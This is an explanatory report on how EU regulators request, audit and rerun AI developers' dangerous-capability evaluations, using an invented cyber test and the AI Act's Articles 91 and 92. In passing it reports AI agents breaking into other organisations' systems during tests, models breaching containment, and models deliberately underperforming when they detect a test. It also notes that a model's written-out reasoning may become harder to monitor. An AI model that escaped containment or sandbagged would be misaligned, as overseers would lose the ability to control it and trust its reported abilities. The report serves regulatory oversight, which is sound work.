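# How regulators demand, check and rerun AI developers' own safety evaluations

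## Developers' evaluation records and the ways to check them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and record the results. Some tests measure ordinary usefulness, such as skill at writing software. Others test safety, including whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, is inclined to do, or can be stopped from doing. The evaluation record is the developer's written account of that test, including the tasks, settings, raw outputs, scores and conclusions. Laws in the European Union and a few US states now require the largest developers to keep such records or publish summaries of them. Authorities then have to decide how far to trust this material, since most of what they know about a model comes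 from its developer.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Its staff put together 200 practice tasks, run the model on them and report a success rate of 40 percent. Real evaluations have the same parts.

| Part | In the invented evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | 200 exercises; in each, the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden password |
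| Model version | A copy from two weeks before release, without the training that makes the released model refuse harmful requests |
| Harness (the software around the model) | A program that gives the model a command line, a notepad for memory and at most 100 commands per attempt |
| Elicitation (the effort to draw out the model's full ability) | Two engineers spend a week improving the prompts |
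| Attempts | Five per task, so 1,000 in all |
| Scoring rule | An attempt succeeds if the model submits the right password; the score is the average over all attempts |
| Conclusion about risk | The developer's threshold for extra safeguards is 60 percent, so it releases the model with its ordinary ones |

A change in almost any row can move the 40 percent while the model's underlying ability stays the same. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, treat the whole setup as a measuring instrument and list small changes that disturb it. A model trained on one prompt format may fail badly when testers use another, and even spacing can shift results by a large amount. With agents (models that act over many steps using tools), the instructions and the starting state of the computer matter too. In one faulty task they describe, the grader looks for a file in a location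 not given in the instructions. If 20 of the 200 cyber tasks had that fault, the developer would probably record 20 failures by the model, and the model would look less dangerous than it is.

Elicitation is harder to specify, because the engineers could always have tried something else. The EU's code of practice for these developers requires methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what likely misusers could do, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The measures it lists include more computing power per attempt, better tools and further training of the model. It is unclear whether one week of prompt work by two engineers would meet that standard.

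The scoring rule can substantially change the reported score. Suppose the model solves 60 of the 200 tasks every time, 40 about half the time, and the remaining 100 never. The average over all attempts is 40 percent. If the developer counts a task as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the same behaviour scores about 49 percent. If all five must succeed, the score is about 31 percent. The 49 percent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

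The conclusion about risk depends on the score and on two human judgments, that 60 percent is the right threshold and that the practice computers resemble real targets. If no defender is watching the practice computers, a score of 40 percent may be accurate and still poorly predict what the model could do against a bank.

### What the law makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* requires these providers to keep up-to-date technical documentation of each model, including its testing process and evaluation results, and to give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Annex XI sets the documentation's minimum contents. Its Section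 2, which covers evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics, results and limitations, applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 requires providers in that top class to evaluate their models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this as one of four duties in the article, alongside reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. Evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act offers little guidance on what that means in practice, which leaves providers to work it out. Article 55 alone doesn't make clear, for example, whether 200 tasks and five attempts are enough.

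Most of the detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily. Its safety chapter commits signatories to give the AI Office a model report containing all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. They must describe how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. They must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it, and they must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission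 another adequate way of complying.

US state laws require less documentation. California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at large frontier developers, companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train the most compute-intensive models. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it keeps the full version for five years. Under this wording, the developer in the example could probably publish a sentence or two giving the 40 percent figure and the threshold, and keep the 1,000 transcripts in its own files.

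Several bodies might examine developers' evaluations more closely. The AI Office can formally request information from a provider, and Article 92 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and private evaluators such as the non-profit METR test models by agreement with the companies.

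### Five ways to check a record

The easiest check is to read the record. A reader of the cyber evaluation can check whether the item-level results, meaning the outcome of every attempt at every task, add up to 400 successes in 1,000. She can also notice that the record never explains how the developer combined the five attempts, or that the developer tested an earlier copy of the model but drew a conclusion about the released one. Sample transcripts help, though five is a small number. If a fault in the harness spoiled one attempt in ten, five random transcripts would miss it 59 percent of the time, while fifty would miss it about 0.5 percent of the time.

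Someone who only reads the record sees only what the developer chose to write. If the staff ran the whole evaluation three times and wrote up only the lowest score, the record would look the same as if they had run it once. An audit could catch this. It is an independent examination of processes and evidence against stated criteria, and it ends in a reasoned opinion. The auditor might compare the record with server logs, ask the engineers who decided what, and find the two missing runs. She could also find that the developer changed the threshold from 50 percent after the results came in. Some audits include running the tests again, but many do not. An auditor who only examines records can confirm that everyone followed the procedure and still miss a software fault that nobody had noticed.

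In reproduction from documentation, an outside team rebuilds the evaluation using only the written record, without help from the developer's staff, and runs it on the model. The team learns whether the record is complete enough for a stranger to use, which an auditor who can question the engineers may never find out. For example, the record might give the limit of 100 commands but omit that the harness also shortened long outputs. If the team gets 25 percent instead of 40, it can't tell from the score alone whether the record is incomplete, the team made a mistake, or the original figure is wrong.

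A rerun can narrow this down. The checker repeats the developer's evaluation with whatever materials and model access she has obtained, ideally the original 200 tasks, the original harness and the same copy of the model. If the score is near 40 percent, the outside team's 25 percent most likely reflected a gap in the written record. If it is 60 percent, the checker can compare the results task by task and look for where they differ. The Code treats these two kinds of check as one. Its glossary defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, and it accepts as evidence either a reproduction by independent third parties or the secure release of those materials to the AI Office. The checks differ, though, because a team that has the original code doesn't test whether the written record would have been enough.

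Even a perfect rerun repeats the original's mistakes. The model will again fail the 20 tasks that don't mention the file location, and the practice computers will still have no defenders. To find weaknesses in the test, a regulator needs its own evaluation, which is a different test that it designs or chooses to address the same question. It might use 80 new tasks, allow 500 commands per attempt and find that the model solves 70 percent of them. That would cast doubt on the developer's decision to release the model with ordinary safeguards. It would not show that the developer misreported anything, since a model can score 40 percent on one test and 70 percent on another. The regulator's own evaluation therefore does not replace the other four checks, and a regulator that suspects a false figure still needs a rerun or an audit.

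### Why regulators doubt these records and still rely on them

The developer chooses the test, the settings and, within the law, what to publish. Companies want high scores on most benchmarks, but in an evaluation of dangerous abilities a low score is more convenient, because a result under the threshold lets the product ship without further safeguards. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody cheats. Engineers might stop improving the prompts after a week, when a month might have added ten points, and be able to defend the decision in good faith.

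Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, argue that the incentive runs deeper than any one test. They observe that evaluation protocols, the logs of adversarial testing and the terms of access often remain under the provider's control, and that outsiders often cannot reproduce a provider's safety claims. Their paper then models a vendor that decides how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The expected penalty in the model is

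λF × q × (p + Δ),

where λF is the scale of the penalty, q the probability of harm, p the chance that the vendor's openness and its customers' monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ the extra exposure from independent audits. The vendor has some control over p and none over Δ. Its best course is to be exactly as open as its customers require and no more, because further openness costs money and makes penalties likelier.

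In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. With moderate costs of switching to another supplier and no independent audits, it falls to 0.27. With strong independent audits as well, it falls to zero. The parameters are round numbers chosen to illustrate the mechanism, not drawn from company data, so the example does not show how large the effect is in practice. It does give regulators a reason to want evidence that the developer does not control, even if they think the developer is honest.

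The Code addresses this problem mainly by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model before release, with adequate access to it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if it can show that the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or that it could not find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could apply often if few qualified evaluators exist.

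Regulators still rely on developers' records, mostly for practical reasons. Before release, only the developer is sure to have the model. The Code lets the developer submit the report to the AI Office as late as the day the model goes on the market, and in some cases up to 15 business days after the due date if it supplies an interim version. The developer also employs the people who know which prompt format and tools suit the model.

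Evaluations also require computing power. If each attempt in the invented evaluation took an hour, 1,000 attempts would take a single machine about six weeks, while a company with a hundred free machines would finish in ten hours. That evaluation covers only one risk, and the Code requires every signatory to assess four (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). It also generally calls for a new report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. El Filali and Bedar's reason for leaving the choice of method to industry as well is that evaluation techniques change so quickly, and depend so closely on how each system works, that a detailed official test could be obsolete soon after it is adopted.

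## The European Commission's requests for documents and information

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information beyond what a developer first handed over. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests later that month.

### How a request works

The rules take up five short paragraphs. The European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026 and marks passages added or changed by the Digital Omnibus, that month's package of amendments to the Act. Nothing in Article 91 is marked, so its wording is apparently original.

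Only the Commission may send Article 91 requests, though in practice its AI Office handles them. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but Article 91 doesn't specify what this involves or how long it lasts. One likely use is to find out which files exist, so that the later request can name them. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers and received information from them between August 2025 and August 2026. During that year, providers already had duties under the Act, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

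A request may cover the documentation that the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission may already have much of this, since its guidance tells providers to submit model reports, safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents through a secure platform called EU SEND. A request may also cover any additional information that is "necessary" for assessing whether the provider complies with the Act. This second category matters more for checking an evaluation because it would include most transcripts and abandoned test runs. However, a provider could dispute what is "necessary", for example by claiming that the Commission can judge its compliance without seeing all 1,000 transcripts of the invented cyber evaluation.

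The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission chooses the length of the deadline. The provider or its representative must supply the information. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for errors and gaps.

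Outside experts can also prompt a request. According to the European Commission's page on the Act's scientific panel, the panel has 60 independent members, most of them academics, who alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods. If the panel needs information for these tasks, it can send the Commission a "duly substantiated request". The Commission may then request the information from the provider if access is necessary and proportionate. It may also decline, and Article 91 gives the panel no power to request the information from the provider directly.

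### Whether a "simple" request binds the recipient

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". He is a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, so he has probably seen at least one of them. The title is confusing because elsewhere in the Act, the recipient of a simple request may ignore it.

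According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the AI Office can send a simple request or issue a formal decision when it seeks information about AI systems it directly supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. Recipients don't have to answer a simple request, but they risk a fine if they give incorrect or misleading information. Article 91, which covers models rather than systems, doesn't make this distinction. It says that the provider "shall supply the information requested". On that wording, a request to a model provider is binding whatever it is called. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also said in June that requests for information would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe.

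The consequences for a provider that doesn't reply are less clear. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) agrees that companies must answer, but says a company that doesn't reply risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request. Mondaq lists ignoring a request as grounds for a fine and doesn't mention a second request. Article 91 doesn't mention one either, and the warning it requires covers bad answers but not missing ones. Most likely, the first request already creates the duty to answer, and the Commission would send another before punishing a failure to reply.

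### The requests of August 2026

The Commission probably sent its first requests on 24 August, though this date rests on Mätzler's account alone. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The same afternoon, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that requests had already gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's mistake may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 August, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September.

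The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how the developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

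It isn't public how many companies received the safety questions. In August Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been talking closely with some of them for months. By 14 October she was saying that requests had gone to all major AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. The Commission may have sent more letters in between, or she may have been imprecise. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluation.

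Judging by the public accounts, the Commission's first requests were mostly questions about companies' practices. A company could answer the question about outside evaluators by describing its access policy. No account mentions a demand for item-level results or transcripts from a particular test, so there is no public sign that the Commission used these requests to check a reported score.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

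The Commission's later questions were narrower. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. They told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

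*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, that the AI Office judged them insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified this. The reported sequence is at least consistent with Article 91, under which one would expect informal contact first and a formal request if that falls short. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control and how well people can still monitor them. Virkkunen told the panel that the security questions in the first requests included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

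After that meeting, panel members contributed questions to the requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The Commission's account does not say that the panel made a formal "substantiated request", and the experts may only have helped draft the requests. The question about every breach is the most relevant to evaluations because it also covers any cases that the companies did not announce.

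According to the news outlet Rapporteur, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If that text becomes harder to follow, or stops reflecting what drives the model's choices, a regulator could have every evaluation transcript and still misjudge why the model failed a task.

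Constantin also reports an objection from lawyers, who say that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. Both summer incidents happened during tests, so if the lawyers are right, the Commission may struggle to show that details of those tests are "necessary" for assessing compliance. The objection looks weaker against a request about the evaluation record of a model already on the market, because Articles 53 and 55 require both the evaluation and the record.

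Very little is public about how companies have answered the Commission's requests. In August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them. The most informative detail so far is that the AI Office reportedly found the earlier voluntary documents insufficient. As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published a reply to a formal request, or any finding on whether the replies were complete. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the answers probably describe how companies guard their models, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the Commission's power to request information is working.

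### Questions about the invented evaluation

Suppose the AI Office wants to check the cyber evaluation in which the model scored 40 percent, below the threshold of 60 percent. Its letter would cite Article 91(1) and say that the purpose of the request is to assess whether the provider evaluated the model as Article 55 requires. The letter might ask six questions and set a deadline of four weeks.

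| Question | A possible answer | What the answer would expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly which copy of the model did you test, and what training came after it? | A copy from two weeks before release; the later training included programming exercises | The released model may be better at cyberattacks than the tested one |
| What did every run score, including the runs you discarded? | There were three runs, which scored 40, 47 and 52 percent | The developer reported the lowest score |
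| What was the result of each attempt at each task? | The model failed every attempt at 100 tasks, including all 20 tasks with a missing file location | Up to 100 of the 600 failed attempts may be the fault of the test |
| Can you supply all 1,000 transcripts? | In 150 other failed attempts, the model hit the limit of 100 commands while still making progress | The limit may have hidden some of the model's ability |
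| Can you supply the harness code? | If the practice computer crashes, the program records a failure | Some failures may have nothing to do with the model |
| Why did you stop improving the prompts, and what was the score after each day? | The engineers moved to another project; the scores were 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 percent | The score was still rising when they stopped |

If luck affects only the 40 tasks that the model solves about half the time, repeat runs with the same settings would nearly always score within two points of 40 percent. A discarded run that scored 52 percent would almost certainly mean that the developer had changed something. In its next letter, the Commission should ask what the developer changed and why it preferred the lower result.

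The item-level results and the transcripts are most useful together. If the model could have solved all 20 faulty tasks, its score would have been 50 percent. If it could have finished all 150 attempts that ran out of commands, its score would have been 55 percent. Either correction alone leaves the model under the threshold, but both together give 65 percent, enough to require the extra safeguards. These are upper limits, and the true figure is probably lower, but the Commission would now have a specific reason to doubt the developer's conclusion, which it couldn't have got from the 40 percent figure or from five sample transcripts.

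The answer about elicitation is harder to use. If the score had kept rising by five points a day, another four days of work would have taken it to 60 percent, but it might equally have stalled at 42. The daily scores do show that the developer had no good evidence that it had reached the model's full ability. Stopping would have been much easier to defend if the last three days had all ended at 40 percent.

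A provider would probably resist handing over its harness code more than its transcripts, because the code may reveal how it gets the best performance out of its models. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice has already agreed to supply more than five samples if the AI Office asks, so it would find it awkward to refuse the transcripts altogether. A request that explains why a particular file matters is easier to defend as "necessary" than one that asks for everything.

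### What the developer doesn't record or hand over

Suppose the developer answers the second question by listing only the 40 percent run. The Commission might catch the omission by comparing answers, for example if the transcripts are labeled "run 3". The threat of a fine for an incomplete answer also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to check with the engineers first. But a dishonest developer could relabel the files. Even an honest one might not know about every run, and would have no file to hand over if an engineer spent an afternoon on a better prompt, got 55 percent on a handful of tasks and saved nothing.

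The Commission also receives its answers in writing, possibly from lawyers who never saw the test. According to Mondaq, Article 75a lets it inspect premises and interview people when the AI Office supervises an AI system directly, but Article 91 gives it no such power over model providers. An interviewer could ask an engineer whether anyone had wanted to keep working on the prompts, and follow up if she hesitated, whereas a written request gets a single answer agreed within the company.

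In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. A request for information can't verify them by itself, because the reply is another declaration by the provider. The signatories therefore call on the Commission to follow its requests with its own evaluations and, where needed, fines.

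Tips can fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Whistleblower Tool through which people who work with AI providers can securely report possible violations. In the example, an engineer who knew about the 47 and 52 percent runs could tell the AI Office, which could then request them by date. The tool is the best remedy for selective reporting because it needs only one informed person. But she has to recognise the problem, and dropping two runs may look to her like ordinary tidying up. If only four people knew about those runs, she may also worry that her employer will guess who reported them.

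The AI Office also has a Complaint Tool that anyone can use, but it covers providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises and doesn't clearly cover suspicions about how a company evaluated a model. Downstream providers, which are businesses that build products on someone else's model, have a separate channel and a right under Article 89(2) to complain about the model's provider. According to Mondaq, such a complaint doesn't establish a violation, but it can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry and send Article 91 requests.

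Downstream providers rarely know how the developer ran its tests, but they see how the released model behaves. For example, a security company might use the model to test its clients' networks and find that it breaks into 70 percent of them. That result would give the Commission a good reason to ask for the transcripts, though it wouldn't prove the 40 percent figure false. The company might still not tell the Commission, since its product depends on continued access to the developer's model.

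## The European Commission's power to evaluate a model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission test a general-purpose model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. In October, The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* described requests for information but no tests under this power. Mätzler's account of enforcement, published on 2 December, is still about information requests.

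### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model itself. First, it may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess whether the provider has met its duties, if the information gathered through requests under Article 91 is insufficient. Second, it may evaluate models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk, to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground doesn't mention Article 91, so the AI Office apparently needn't send an information request first.

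The AI Office may investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must give its reasons. The phrase "in particular" suggests that the office can also act without an alert, for example after a tip from an engineer. An alert doesn't require the office to test anything.

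On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's approval. Before requesting access, it may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider to learn about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. Article 92 states the purpose of this dialogue more clearly than Article 91 does.

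BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory because it might show that access is unnecessary. The final regulation leaves it optional. A dialogue would often save time, since the developer's engineers could explain the harness before anyone tried to run it, but it would also warn the developer that a test was coming.

### Rerunning a test when the record looks complete

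Suppose the developer in the invented cyber evaluation has answered every question from the Commission. It ran the test once, and the model scored 40 percent. It supplied all 1,000 transcripts, none of the tasks is faulty, and the score had stopped rising days before the engineers finished working on the prompts. It is unclear whether the Commission could then use the compliance ground to rerun the test only to confirm the result.

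CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, argued during the consultation on the regulation that model access should be a last resort. It points out that the Commission may evaluate a model to assess compliance only when the information it has gathered is insufficient, and that Article 78(2) limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary for their work. On this reading, the Commission has no case for a rerun when the developer has supplied everything and nothing looks wrong. The structure of Article 92 gives this reading some support. If the Commission could call any record insufficient merely because the provider wrote it, the insufficiency condition would never prevent an evaluation.

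The argument for a broader reading is that the information must be sufficient to assess compliance. A provider in the top class must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, and even a full set of files may not show whether it did. The transcripts show how the model behaved with one set of prompts and tools, but they can't show what it would have done with better ones or prove that nobody altered them. The Act's wording also supports this reading. Article 91 requires a warning about "incomplete" answers, while Article 92 uses the word "insufficient", which could include a complete answer that still doesn't establish whether the provider complied.

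The broader reading seems more convincing, but the Commission would be wise to have a specific reason for doubt. The security company's finding that the released model broke into 70 percent of its clients' networks would be one. A random spot check of a record that nobody had questioned would be much harder to defend. The Commission left CCIA Europe's "last resort" condition out of the final regulation, but this doesn't prove the broader reading correct, because an implementing regulation can't give the Commission more power than the Act does.

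This dispute matters less for the most capable models because of the systemic-risk ground. The EU's code of practice covers cyber offence, so a new run of the cyber evaluation could count as investigating a systemic risk even if the record had no gaps. The Commission would have to justify the test by the danger the model might pose, but the same 1,000 attempts would also show whether the developer's score can be reproduced. The Commission can't test less capable models on this ground, but Article 55 doesn't require their providers to evaluate them.

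### What an access decision can order

The Commission gets access to a model by adopting a decision. Article 92 requires the same formalities for this decision as for an information request, and the Commission must also give its reasons. Under the Commission's regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access.

The decision may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how many requests it can handle in a given time). These requirements could decide whether a rerun is feasible. The invented evaluation has 1,000 attempts of up to 100 commands each, so it might need 100,000 calls to the model. If the provider allowed only 1,000 calls a day, the rerun could take 100 days.

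The regulation lists several kinds of access that the decision may order. It doesn't define them, so some of these descriptions are interpretations:

- **APIs:** connections through which outside software sends the model prompts and receives its answers
- **Internal access:** probably use of the model through the company's own systems
- **Source code:** the programs that the company wrote, which might include the harness
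- **Weights:** the numbers that a model learns in training, with which anyone who has enough computing power can run a copy
- **Hosting infrastructure:** the computers and software on which the model runs
- **System state:** information stored while the model works, such as its notes, which the Commission may inspect and modify

The Commission's access to a model must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include, but isn't limited to, every level of access that the provider gives its employees. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had objected that employee access is an inconsistent standard because it depends on the provider (PPC Land, 2026). One company might let a dozen researchers download the weights while another lets nobody do so. The final wording mostly removes this problem, since the stricter company can't refuse a request merely because its own staff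 lack the same access. However, AI & Partners had asked for access that is "necessary and proportionate", which is a stricter test than "appropriate".

BSA wanted the Commission to remove source code, weights and employee-level access from the list. Its strongest argument is that governments increasingly expect developers to guard weights closely, and that every extra person who can reach them makes theft easier. BSA also notes that the code of practice lets outside evaluators work through an API, at the company's premises or on secure hardware, without requiring access to weights.

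Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, takes the opposite view on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He argues that tests through an API can miss some systemic risks. He cites, for example, METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its setup could not reliably detect whether a model was underperforming on purpose.

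Whether the Commission should demand a model's weights depends on the purpose of the test. To repeat the cyber evaluation, it would mainly need API access and the harness, so demanding the weights would look excessive. The demand would be easier to justify if transcripts suggested that the model had detected the test and deliberately underperformed. Even then, experts could examine the weights on the developer's machines, which would reduce the risk of theft.

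BSA points out that models often run on cloud services that the provider doesn't own, and that an open model may run on thousands of computers belonging to strangers. It asked the Commission to request access only to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the final text contains no such limit. This may not matter much for open models, because the Commission can download the weights and would need the provider's help only for unpublished materials such as the harness.

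BSA also objected to the power to "modify" the system state, arguing that Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, not interfere with it. The regulation keeps the word but applies it to changes "during interaction with the model". That probably means changes within a test session, such as editing the model's notepad to see whether it behaves differently, and not changes to the service the public uses.

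Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. Without this rule, an ordinary defence such as a filter that blocks suspected hackers would probably block the Commission after it sent a few hundred requests asking the model to break into computers.

In the invented evaluation, the developer tested a copy of the model without refusal training. If the Commission could rerun the evaluation only on the released version, the model might refuse most of the tasks and score 5 percent, and the Commission would learn little about the original score of 40 percent. Uuk asked for an explicit right to test versions both with and without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention this, but the rule against constraints and the reference to employee-level access probably allow the Commission to demand the earlier copy. The developer might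 reply that a pre-release copy is a development model, which the Act doesn't cover.

Providers must give access without undue delay and within the Commission's deadline. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it passes. AI & Partners had complained that a provider couldn't contest the terms before having to comply, and the final regulation still has no special procedure for this. A provider could presumably challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it might have to give access in the meantime.

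### Switching off the provider's logs

The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could track or record its access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. For example, if the Commission tests a model on its own cyber tasks and the provider can read them in its logs, the provider can train the model to refuse them or work out what the Commission suspects. Uuk supports the power for this reason.

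CCIA Europe and BSA both asked the Commission to drop the provision on switching off logs. CCIA Europe argues that switching them off conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55 to keep the model secure, and perhaps with data protection and financial rules. BSA says that a provider without logs can't check that evaluators used its code or weights only for the evaluation.

These objections are more serious when access is deeper. Missing logs do limited harm when an expert sends prompts through an API, but if she can copy the weights, the logs may be the only way to find out later whether she did. A sensible arrangement would let the provider record who connected and how much data left its servers, but not the prompts or the answers. BSA suggested a logging protocol agreed by both sides, and CCIA Europe proposed controlled test environments. The regulation requires neither, but the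 words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to use them.

### Choosing outside experts

The Commission normally uses a call for expressions of interest to appoint independent experts for an evaluation. It can use the call to build a standing list and pick people from it later without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through a procedure in the EU's financial rules.

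CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel, arguing that the panel's job is to give alerts and advice. This objection is legally weak, because Article 92 names the panel as a source of experts. Direct appointments could still create a conflict of interest, because a panel member who helped write an alert about a model might later test whether the alert was right.

When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with the model's provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. If the provider paid a testing firm in March to check its cyber evaluation, the Commission would have to consider that contract when appointing experts in September,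 but could still appoint the firm. Every expert must make a declaration of interest and remain independent throughout the appointment.

Uuk argues that these rules are weaker than those of other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have had jobs in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five years. The draft also focused on contracts, leaving out research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards.

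He accepts that strict rules would currently exclude too many of the few qualified people. He therefore proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028 if they cut their current ties. From then on, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. He also wanted to bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment. The regulation includes none of these bans, so an expert could take a job at a company the month after evaluating its model.

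Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or can use, suitable information security protocols. Experts must maintain these protocols and protect the secrets they see. CCIA Europe also asked for a rule barring experts from evaluating several competing companies, because an expert might leak one company's secrets to another. The regulation contains no such rule, and one would be hard to apply because there are so few qualified evaluators.

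A provider may submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert fails to meet the criteria, but it can't veto the expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert when the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, which is a demanding standard. For example, evidence that an expert's research group receives computing credits from a rival might raise reasonable suspicion without meeting that standard. The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, apparently because of a drafting error.

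### What changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted on its draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). PPC Land quotes much of the draft, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises it. Together with the consultation responses, they show these changes:

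| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope of access | No test of necessity, in BSA's reading | Access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | All levels that employees have | All levels that employees have, and possibly more |
| Obstacles and speed | Apparently no rule | No constraints that "materially impede" the test; optional minimum performance |
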